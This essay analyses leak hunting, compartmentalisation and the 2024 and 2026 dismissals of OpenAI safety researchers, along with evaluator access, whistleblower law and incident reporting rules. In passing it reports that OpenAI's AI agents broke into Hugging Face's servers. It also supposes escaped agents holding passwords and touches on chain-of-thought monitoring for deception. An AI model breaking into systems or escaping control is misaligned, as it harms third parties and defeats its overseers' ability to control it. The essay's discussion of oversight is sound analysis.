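In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give the model the text of any news story about the company's internal affairs. The model, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and emails, identifies files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

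The Decoder's account of the report refers to people who had access to a file, while Ben's Bites' *Source* refers to access logs, which record who opened it. Usually, far fewer people open a file than have access to it.

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and a news story reveals a new model's codename, launch date and score on a test. The tool finds the codename in a document that 400 people can open, the date in a chat channel with 250 members, and the score on a page open to 120. If one person got all three details from these places, that person must be on all three access lists. If the lists were unrelated, they would have only about one name in common (3,000 × 400/3,000 × 250/3,000 × 120/3,000 ≈ 1.3), and the search would nearly have identified the leaker. But people on the same team usually have access to the same things, so the real overlap might be 24 people, at least 23 of whom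 are innocent.

Access logs might show that only nine of the 24 opened all three items in the month before the story, but eight of those nine would still be innocent. Investigators may then look for unusual behaviour, such as opening the test results the night before publication. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the source did this and a 10% chance that each innocent colleague did. On average, the check would flag 0.8 guilty people and 0.8 innocent ones, so a flagged employee is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

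All this assumes a single source who read the files. Reporters often combine information from several people. If one employee revealed the codename and another the test score, perhaps neither is on all three lists, in which case everyone the search identifies is innocent. The same can happen if the source heard the details over lunch. The leaker might not work for the company. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Whoever planted it could have learned what executives said there without opening any files.

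The search is therefore a reasonable way to decide whom to talk to first, but a poor basis for punishing anyone. A company could get stronger evidence by giving each employee a slightly different version of a document, as a client can do with its suppliers. Even then, the leaker might have photographed a colleague's copy.

The tool also weakens the compartments, because it has to search all the projects that OpenAI keeps apart to find every place where a secret appears. An intruder who took control of the tool, or a dishonest member of the security team, could search them too. OpenAI could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each search and by having the tool return only file names.

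### Whether the controls reduce leaks

None of these reports compares the number of leaks at OpenAI before and after it introduced the controls, so they provide no evidence that compartments, vetting or the search tool reduce leaking. French-Owen regularly saw news about the company in the press before OpenAI had told its staff. A lot of information was still leaking while tenting was in use, though more might have leaked without it.

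OpenAI parted ways with three researchers in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. More such cases could mean either more leaks or better detection. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the concerns covered access to code, research documents and internal tools, and that OpenAI says it protects its sensitive systems. The concerns and OpenAI's statement could both be accurate, since some of the warnings are years old.

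A company would struggle to measure the effect even with full access to its own records. To tell reliably whether a control had cut a secret's yearly chance of leaking from 40% to 20%, it would need to follow about 80 similar secrets with the control and 80 without it for a year. It would also miss any secret that an employee quietly passed to a rival.

### The case for tighter secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo to OpenAI's board had warned about foreign theft, argued in detail for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. He thought leading developers were close to the research breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across intellectual work. Stealing those methods, he argued, could be worth as much to China as having at least ten times the computing power. Yet by his account, thousands of people had access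 to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and some talked about them at parties.

He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. A developer could vet and monitor those few closely, while a larger group knew only the general idea. If each person who knew the details had a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, cutting that group from 2,000 people to 50 would lower the yearly chance of any leak from 86% to 5%.

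Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as an example of companies that successfully keep secrets. Their employees could destroy the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their edge. But trading firms often make departing staff wait months before joining a rival, and California law generally bars AI developers from doing the same.

Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that security slows research. A 10% slowdown might hurt one company against its American competitors, but he argues that the country is better off advancing at 90% of full speed than letting rivals steal everything. This holds only if the controls work, and he cites an expert who thought that even after a crash programme to improve a private company's security, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its top priority. His argument for compartments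 is more convincing for ordinary industrial espionage, which he thinks companies could resist on their own.

He believes secrecy would also make AI safer. A developer one or two years ahead of its rivals has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, while one a month or two ahead will be under great pressure to continue.

### The case against it

Tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development, according to the Financial Times' sources. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one said. The same person added that OpenAI later became better at giving people access to only what they needed, so some of the trouble may have come from a clumsy rollout.

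Compartments can also lead to duplicated work, because a team may spend months on an idea without knowing that another team has already tried it. French-Owen saw three or four prototypes of Codex and about half a dozen versions of some software libraries. He blames a culture in which people start projects without asking permission, not secrecy, so his account is weak evidence that compartments cause duplication. He also says that when the Codex team needed help to meet its launch date, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined it the next day. Strict compartments could make such quick moves harder.

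A more serious worry is that secrecy reduces criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that if a company builds AGI in secret, only a few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether it is trustworthy. He says a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials will decide which of the checkers' concerns to ignore.

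The formula for leaks also applies to finding mistakes. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, 30 reviewers have about a 45% chance of finding it, and 300 are almost certain to. Reviewers in one compartment have read the same documents and depend on the same managers, so they are not really independent, and adding outsiders may help more than adding colleagues. Compartments can slow safety research in particular, because much of it involves experimenting on the newest models.

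The public also learns less about danger. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it, and he expected them to keep AGI secret for longer. He had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. That problem is different from tenting, but both restrict what outsiders hear.

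Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race to build AGI worse. He changed his mind because he now expects that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway and that China will find out what American companies are doing. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison gives weaker support for openness about research methods, because Soviet spies had to steal the bomb's design, and better security might have delayed them.

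Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner agree that companies should protect model weights. Aschenbrenner mainly wants companies to hide how they train their models, while Kokotajlo mainly wants them to publish what the models can do and why they believe the models are safe. A company could largely do both by keeping its training methods in compartments and publishing its test results. The conflict is hardest to avoid when the evidence that a model is safe depends on a secret method, because outsiders cannot check the evidence without learning the method.

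*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal ways for staff to dissent, protected channels for raising concerns and stronger whistleblower protections. These would give employees an alternative to the press only if they trusted the channels. Whistleblowers can look like any other leakers in access logs, so a company with a leak-search tool would also need to bar its security team from using it to identify people who report concerns through these channels.

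## OpenAI's dismissals over shared information, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI dismissed two employees in 2024 and three in 2026 over their handling of information. At least four of the five have publicly denied wrongdoing, and their disputes with the company are mostly about what its rules allowed. A leak search can show who opened a file and sometimes who sent it, but not whether that person had permission.

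### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two employees for alleged leaking: Aschenbrenner, who had written the memo about foreign theft, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. It was unclear what either had allegedly leaked. Both had worked on safety. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous autumn.

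Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. According to his account, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI #8*, he had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, and OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board his memo. A team then went through all his communications. OpenAI also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner said such conversations were normal at the company.

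OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but he says the company told him it was why he was dismissed rather than warned. Mowshowitz argued that if a full search found nothing worse, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than a typical employee of an AI developer. He also cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's account and might leave things out. The account does not help in judging the case against Izmailov.

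### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI told CBS News the same day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

The three replied on 8 October with a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's working norms and that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered on X the next morning, saying they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI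 also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI did not say which policies the three had violated. It told Fortune there had been a number of violations but did not link them to any particular event, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

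The three also denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about Astra, then OpenAI's latest model. The article raised concerns that new techniques had made the model harder to monitor. The three wrote that they did not know the source and that the article had damaged their work. OpenAI does not accuse them of that leak in any of its quoted statements.

### Korbak's contact with METR

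METR is an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI asked it to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI had told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of "the way I communicated with METR".

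Korbak could be right about his job and still have told METR something OpenAI had not agreed to share. OpenAI has not said whether it objected to what he told METR, or to when or how he told them. The letter gives no examples of what he shared, perhaps because they would disclose more confidential information.

The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", whereas Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They wrote that Korbak had "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood, a weaker claim than saying he had followed them.

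OpenAI's publications give each side some support. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* discussed the confidentiality and publication terms for its work with outside testers, so the company had some terms in place before METR's investigation. But it published its principles for outside assessors only on 22 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), weeks after METR's report came out. Neither document shows what OpenAI had told Korbak to do in July and August, and a message from his manager at the time would be better evidence of that than any published policy.

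METR presumably still has whatever Korbak sent it. If OpenAI agreed, METR could help an independent reviewer establish what it received, but not whether Korbak had permission to send it.

### Balesni's work with other companies

Balesni was working on commitments among AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably developers can detect misbehaviour this way. A company might give up monitorability for a more capable design if it expects its rivals to do the same, so Balesni wanted several companies to commit together. Negotiating this effectively required him to talk to people outside OpenAI.

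According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Like Aschenbrenner, he relied partly on his own judgement of what was sensitive.

Removing details makes a document less harmful but does not authorise anyone to share the rest. If an engineer deleted the description of a new model design but left in a sentence saying that monitorability fell sharply after a change in training, a rival could still learn that OpenAI had changed something important. But if Balesni's managers read the edited documents and approved them, OpenAI would have little basis for calling this a leak. He "checked in" with them, which could mean that they approved each document or only that they knew about the project.

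OpenAI has not disclosed what he shared or who received it, and the letter does not include the reason OpenAI gave him. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Nothing either side has published confirms that motive.

### Wang's access to an executive's email

Wang, a program manager, said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox, unlabelled and mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

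If her account is accurate, the incident was at most a minor internal leak, which OpenAI could have prevented by removing the access when she first asked. She does not describe any information leaving the company.

Wang's account should be the easiest of the three to check. The IT department should have a record of her requests, the email system may have logged which messages she opened, and the executive would know when she reported the mistake. Dismissal looks harsh if she opened one sensitive message, but much more reasonable if she regularly read the executive's correspondence after the recruiting work ended. OpenAI holds these records, and Wang probably lost access to her copies when she left.

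### A pattern without details

OpenAI describes a pattern of misconduct, but the reasons Korbak and Wang report have little in common. Investigators looking for the source of one leak might have reviewed the three employees' messages and found unrelated violations. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not said what prompted its investigation, but such a review would resemble the one Aschenbrenner described in 2024.

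A review of that kind can uncover misconduct, but it can also be unfair to people who deal with outsiders every day, because they leave far more messages for an investigator to question. To judge them fairly, OpenAI would need to know whether colleagues in similar jobs had done the same things without being punished.

The letter also mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo". The three wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they could not respond. If the memo influenced the decision, the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard were incomplete.

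OpenAI has good reasons not to publish everything. The details might reveal the information it was trying to protect, and a former employee could sue over an accusation that turned out to be false. But the company could still give each person a private written explanation, which Korbak says he did not get.

### Rules for sharing with evaluators

Whether Korbak leaked anything depends on what his messages contained, what OpenAI had authorised METR to receive, and what it had authorised him to send.

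An outside evaluator that learns only public facts can do little more than a journalist could. For an earlier project, the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed unpublished evidence from the companies. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

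This arrangement separates what the evaluator may learn from what the public may learn. If an employee tells the evaluator too much, the company can ask the evaluator to delete the information and leave it out of the report. The mistake may still be serious, particularly if it exposes a customer's data, but it is much easier to contain than a leak to a newspaper.

A company's rules should name the employees who may talk to the evaluator and the people at the evaluator who may receive confidential information. They should also list the subjects those employees can discuss freely and specify who decides about everything else. Telling employees to "use good judgement" is not enough, because a safety researcher and a company lawyer can both use good judgement and disagree about the same document.

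The rules matter most in an emergency. Suppose evaluators discover on a Saturday night that escaped AI agents may still hold another company's passwords, and the evaluators need an internal log to find out which ones. The employee dealing with them cannot wait until the lawyers return on Monday. An executive with authority to release the log should be on call, with a deputy. The rules also have to cover whether the employee may send the log if neither replies within an hour. A company could allow this when the information would help stop an attack in progress, and otherwise require the employee to wait.

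Employees should record each decision as they make it. If a dispute arises months later, the employee and the company can then use the record to prove whether the employee had permission.

### The assessor agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three urged OpenAI to keep that promise and worried that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow what evaluators could see.

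OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will choose its own priorities within the access that it and OpenAI agree on.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a broader assignment but limited time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, analyses the internal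 workings of models and will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

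Under a stricter rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule lets employees speak more freely, because a careless remark will not go straight into a public report. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI may be able to guess who spoke, and an employee who remembers the October dismissals might prefer to say nothing.

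Under OpenAI's principles, assessors must also give the company time to fix problems before publishing their findings. This is sensible if they find a security weakness that an attacker could exploit, but there is less reason to wait if they find only that a test was badly designed.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises OpenAI for choosing credible assessors without being forced to. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

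The critics are right that this is not the access an employee has. A long-time employee can follow up a chance remark or notice that a project has changed, while an assessor there for six weeks has to know roughly what to look for. But "employee-level" was always an imprecise promise, because OpenAI reportedly restricts what its own staff can see of each other's work. A list of the systems each assessor can use would be easier to check.

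### Whistleblower law

American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report to the authorities or to their own managers. None of the main measures that apply to AI developers clearly protects an employee who gives confidential information to a private evaluator.

| Measure | Who can receive the information | Does it cover a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
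| Immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Not directly |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in 2025 | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | No |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting these concerns.

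SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a safety employee who reasonably believes OpenAI is violating it can tell the attorney general. The law would not protect the same employee for telling METR.

The law might still help somebody in Balesni's position. He would first have to show that he had given his managers a protected warning, and a general concern that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough. If he could also show that the warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

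The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law from liability under trade-secret law, but does not itself stop the employer from dismissing him. The Act covers reports made to a government official "directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that he passed information to the authorities through an evaluator. That argument would not cover information he gave the evaluator only to help it test a model.

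Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI-related violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Unlike SB 53, it would also protect contractors. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

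In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith through its listed channels. OpenAI also recognises their right to report to government agencies and has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a leading developer at the time, though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs for comparison.

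Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to disclosures to private evaluators, who may understand a technical warning better than a regulator would. The law would need to define "evaluator" carefully, or a rival company could set up a testing organisation to collect secrets. One solution would be a public list of approved evaluators with a legal duty of confidentiality.

Even that might not have helped Korbak, who says he was doing his job and does not claim he was reporting wrongdoing to METR. Someone in his position mainly needs clear permission from his employer to share the information.

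### The claimed chilling effect

Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three accuse OpenAI of punishing them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

The evidence that colleagues are afraid comes mainly from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who have an interest in how the public sees the decision. Better evidence from current staff would be hard to get, because frightened employees are unlikely to say so under their own names. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition *Pacing the Frontier*, so many were willing to take a public position on safety before the dismissals. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would be some evidence of a chilling effect, although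 some employees might decline because they disagreed with the new petition.

The assessors now working inside OpenAI may be able to observe the effect more directly. They will notice if employees insist on a lawyer's approval before answering routine questions, and those who worked with OpenAI before October can compare this with how employees responded then.

OpenAI's argument about trust also deserves weight. Safety researchers see unreleased models and learn about weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. If the company could not rely on them to follow its rules, it would have to show them less, and their research would suffer. Ignoring real violations could also make executives less willing to give outside evaluators access, since evaluators depend on employees to share confidential information without sharing too much.

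But this argument depends on employees knowing the rules. If Korbak ignored a written instruction, other staff can avoid dismissal by following theirs. If OpenAI dismissed him for a reasonable decision under rules that were still changing, cautious colleagues will tell evaluators less than the company allows. They have little to gain personally from a full answer and could lose their jobs over one.

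The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without conceding anything about the dismissals. It could also ask its Safety and Security Committee, one of the letter's recipients, to review the messages and email logs privately and report whether the three had broken rules that existed at the time.

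## What response and communications plans should assume

Korbak and his colleagues complained that OpenAI was still writing its policies while it investigated them. A company that plans its response to a leak after the leak has started has a similar problem and less time. NIST's response cycle lists the steps to take but says little about what to expect when the information is already outside. The incidents since 2023 suggest six assumptions to start from:

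- a copy survives
- outsiders may notice first
- the first estimate of the leak's size is too small
- more documents will appear
- outsiders will read the company's internal messages about the leak
- the response can itself do harm

Any of these can be wrong in a particular case, and the cost of being wrong varies a lot.

### Copies, discovery and scope

If a copy of the leaked information survives, the company should spend its first hours making that copy less useful. Replacing leaked credentials is cheap even if nobody copied them. If replacing a set of keys costs $20,000 in staff time and a thief could do $2 million of damage with them, replacing them is worthwhile when there is more than a 1% chance that somebody has a copy. But abandoning a $20 million research project because a rival may have read about it is probably a mistake even if the rival did, since the method still works. A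 plan should therefore make revoking keys automatic and leave changes of strategy for later. It should still require staff to close the original source of the leak at once, because some leaks have few readers at first.

Outsiders noticed several of the leaks early. A security researcher publicised the Claude Code file, GitGuardian found xAI's keys and Fortune told Anthropic about its drafts. This probably happens less often than these cases suggest, because a leak that a company finds and fixes itself rarely becomes public. But preparing for outside reports requires little more than an address that somebody reads at all hours and a press office that knows which engineer to wake. The main drawback is time wasted on mistaken reports. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to check media reports and social media posts for serious incidents,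 according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In California, the state emergency office (Cal OES) could hear of an incident before the company does, because its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from the public.

First estimates tend to be too small because responders start with what they have already found. When hackers stole Mercor's data, few people would have guessed that it might help strangers find an unreleased Anthropic model. A company should preserve its logs immediately, say what it has checked so far and give a time for its next update. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's concern that such evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten before a company learns of an incident. Overestimating also causes problems. If a company warns 50,000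 customers and only 500 are affected, the other 49,500 get a false alarm and may ignore the next warning. It is better to warn the 500 as soon as the company can identify them, and to tell the rest what it doesn't yet know.

More documents often leak after the first, because the leaker may have others and a published story encourages more people to talk. Before a company denies anything, it should find its own records on the subject and assume that readers will see them. In 2024, Sam Altman said he had not known about a harsh term in OpenAI's exit agreements. His statement looked much weaker after Vox published company documents with similar terms and his signature. Planning for further leaks delays the response, and a lawyer who tries to imagine every document that might appear will never approve a statement. Narrow claims help, because "we closed the file store at 3 p.m." is quick to check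 and hard for a later document to contradict.

### Messages to staff

On 30 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held a meeting for all Meta staff, and his comments reached several news outlets almost immediately. Guy Rosen, the company's chief information security officer, sent employees a warning memo the same day. *‘There Are Repercussions’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he reminded them Meta had recently fired people for leaking. Somebody promptly gave the memo to The Verge, as Fortune (2025) also reports.

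Something similar had happened seven years earlier at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Its chief lawyer told staff in a memo that leakers would lose their jobs and could face personal financial liability, and the memo soon reached the news site Cheddar, according to Morris (2018, *Leaked Snap Memo Says Employees Could Go to Jail*).

These episodes show that a company should not put anything in a warning that it would be embarrassed to see in print. They are not evidence that such warnings fail, because a warning could persuade nine out of ten would-be leakers to keep quiet and still be leaked by the tenth.

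A memo by Anthropic's Dario Amodei did more damage. On Friday 27 February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, he wrote to staff about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that the 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees. A leak was likely with that many readers. Amodei called the deal "80% safety theater" and accused the Trump administration of punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) was discussing the memo by the following Wednesday.

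Amodei apologised on Thursday, six days after he sent the memo. He also confirmed that Anthropic had officially received the government's designation as a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The company still planned to sue over the designation (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). The dispute was older than the memo, so the leak can't have started it. But the timing was very bad, because Amodei was trying to negotiate directly with a senior Pentagon official and The Decoder reports that investors were pressing for de-escalation.

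An internal memo by Altman about the same deal also appeared on social media that week. In it, he said OpenAI was renegotiating the agreement to explicitly prohibit the use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The admission was embarrassing, but outsiders could read the memo as explaining a change they had asked for. Amodei's memo, by contrast, contained insults that served no purpose outside the company and probably little inside it.

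After a leak, the message to staff should contain the same facts as the public statement, plus practical instructions. No one at the company should put in writing guesses about who did it, private opinions about the reporter, or jokes. Companies should not have staff discuss the incident in self-deleting messages to get around this, because investigators and courts may need those records.

Assuming that everything leaks has a drawback even when the assumption is right, because executives become less open with staff. Zuckerberg complained to staff that "we try to be really open and then everything I say leaks", and TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Warns Employees ‘Buckle Up,’ Complains About Leaks* reports that he said he would stop being so forthcoming. According to Xataka On's *Mark Zuckerberg Threatens to Fire Employees Who Leak Information*, Meta's executives began skipping staff questions whose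 answers might be "unproductive" if they leaked. Employees may well have wanted answers to those questions most, and people who get no answers from their managers have more reason to look for them in the press. The assumption matters most for anything written to thousands of people, and a chief executive can still be frank in a small meeting.

### Harm from the response

The response to a leak can hurt people who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's overbroad takedown disabled thousands of repositories, and a search for a leaker can easily implicate innocent employees. To reduce this risk, a company can sort its response steps by how easily it can reverse them. The engineer on duty can disable a key or close a file store alone, because she can undo either in minutes. A sworn legal notice, a public accusation or a dismissal should need a second person to ask who else it will affect.

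If copies double every 30 minutes, spending 20 minutes on this check lets their number grow by about 59% (2^(20/30) ≈ 1.59). But the company was not going to remove every copy anyway, and 20 minutes might have been enough for Anthropic to discover that its notice covered forks of its own public repository.

### Announcing bad news first

Communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested this in an experiment published in 2005, in which people read about a company in a crisis. Readers rated the company as more credible when it had disclosed the crisis itself, and they also tended to think the crisis was less severe.

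However, people who read about a company in an experiment have little at stake and give their opinion straight away. Customers whose data has leaked may care much more about the data than about who announced the leak. A real story can also last for weeks, as Anthropic found with its draft bill.

A bigger limitation is that such experiments compare a company that speaks first with one that somebody else exposes. Companies deciding whether to announce a leak often hope for a third outcome, in which nobody finds out. If exposure by a journalist would do a company twice as much harm as its own announcement, and the company considers only its own interests, it does better on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a document on a public website the chance is close to 100%, so the company should speak first if it still can. For an intrusion that only its own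 staff know about, the chance may be much lower, and such experiments are little help. The people whose information leaked may need to protect themselves in either case, which is a better reason for telling them than any effect on the company's reputation.

### Reporting deadlines

For some leaks the law or a voluntary commitment settles whether to tell the authorities.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
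|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred; the same 24-hour rule | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
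| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the company's model, including theft of its weights | Five days after the company learns of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| European data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible | The data-protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |
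| US securities rules, for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing |

The two state laws require companies to report incidents in surprisingly few circumstances. In the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt or the theft contributed to another disaster that the law covers. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

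An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered the theft or accidental release of weights if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final version, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is narrower and has nearly the same definition as California's. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare the new office reports about minor incidents. But the earlier text would have been more useful for containment, because officials can prepare for the misuse of stolen weights only if they hear about the theft beforehand.

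New York's deadline is still much tighter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Large developers that miss it face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law defines a large developer as one with over $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

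Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could matter more than the deadlines to whoever drafts the first statement. A developer that claims, without checking, that a thief could do no serious harm with its stolen weights might break the law as well as embarrass itself later.

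The EU code is better suited to leaks because it can apply before anyone is hurt. It defines exfiltration as the access or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The company can say in its initial report that some facts are still missing. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm as far as possible and dealt with the related risks, so the case can close even if a copy survives. The code's other deadlines range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether that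 holds in practice.

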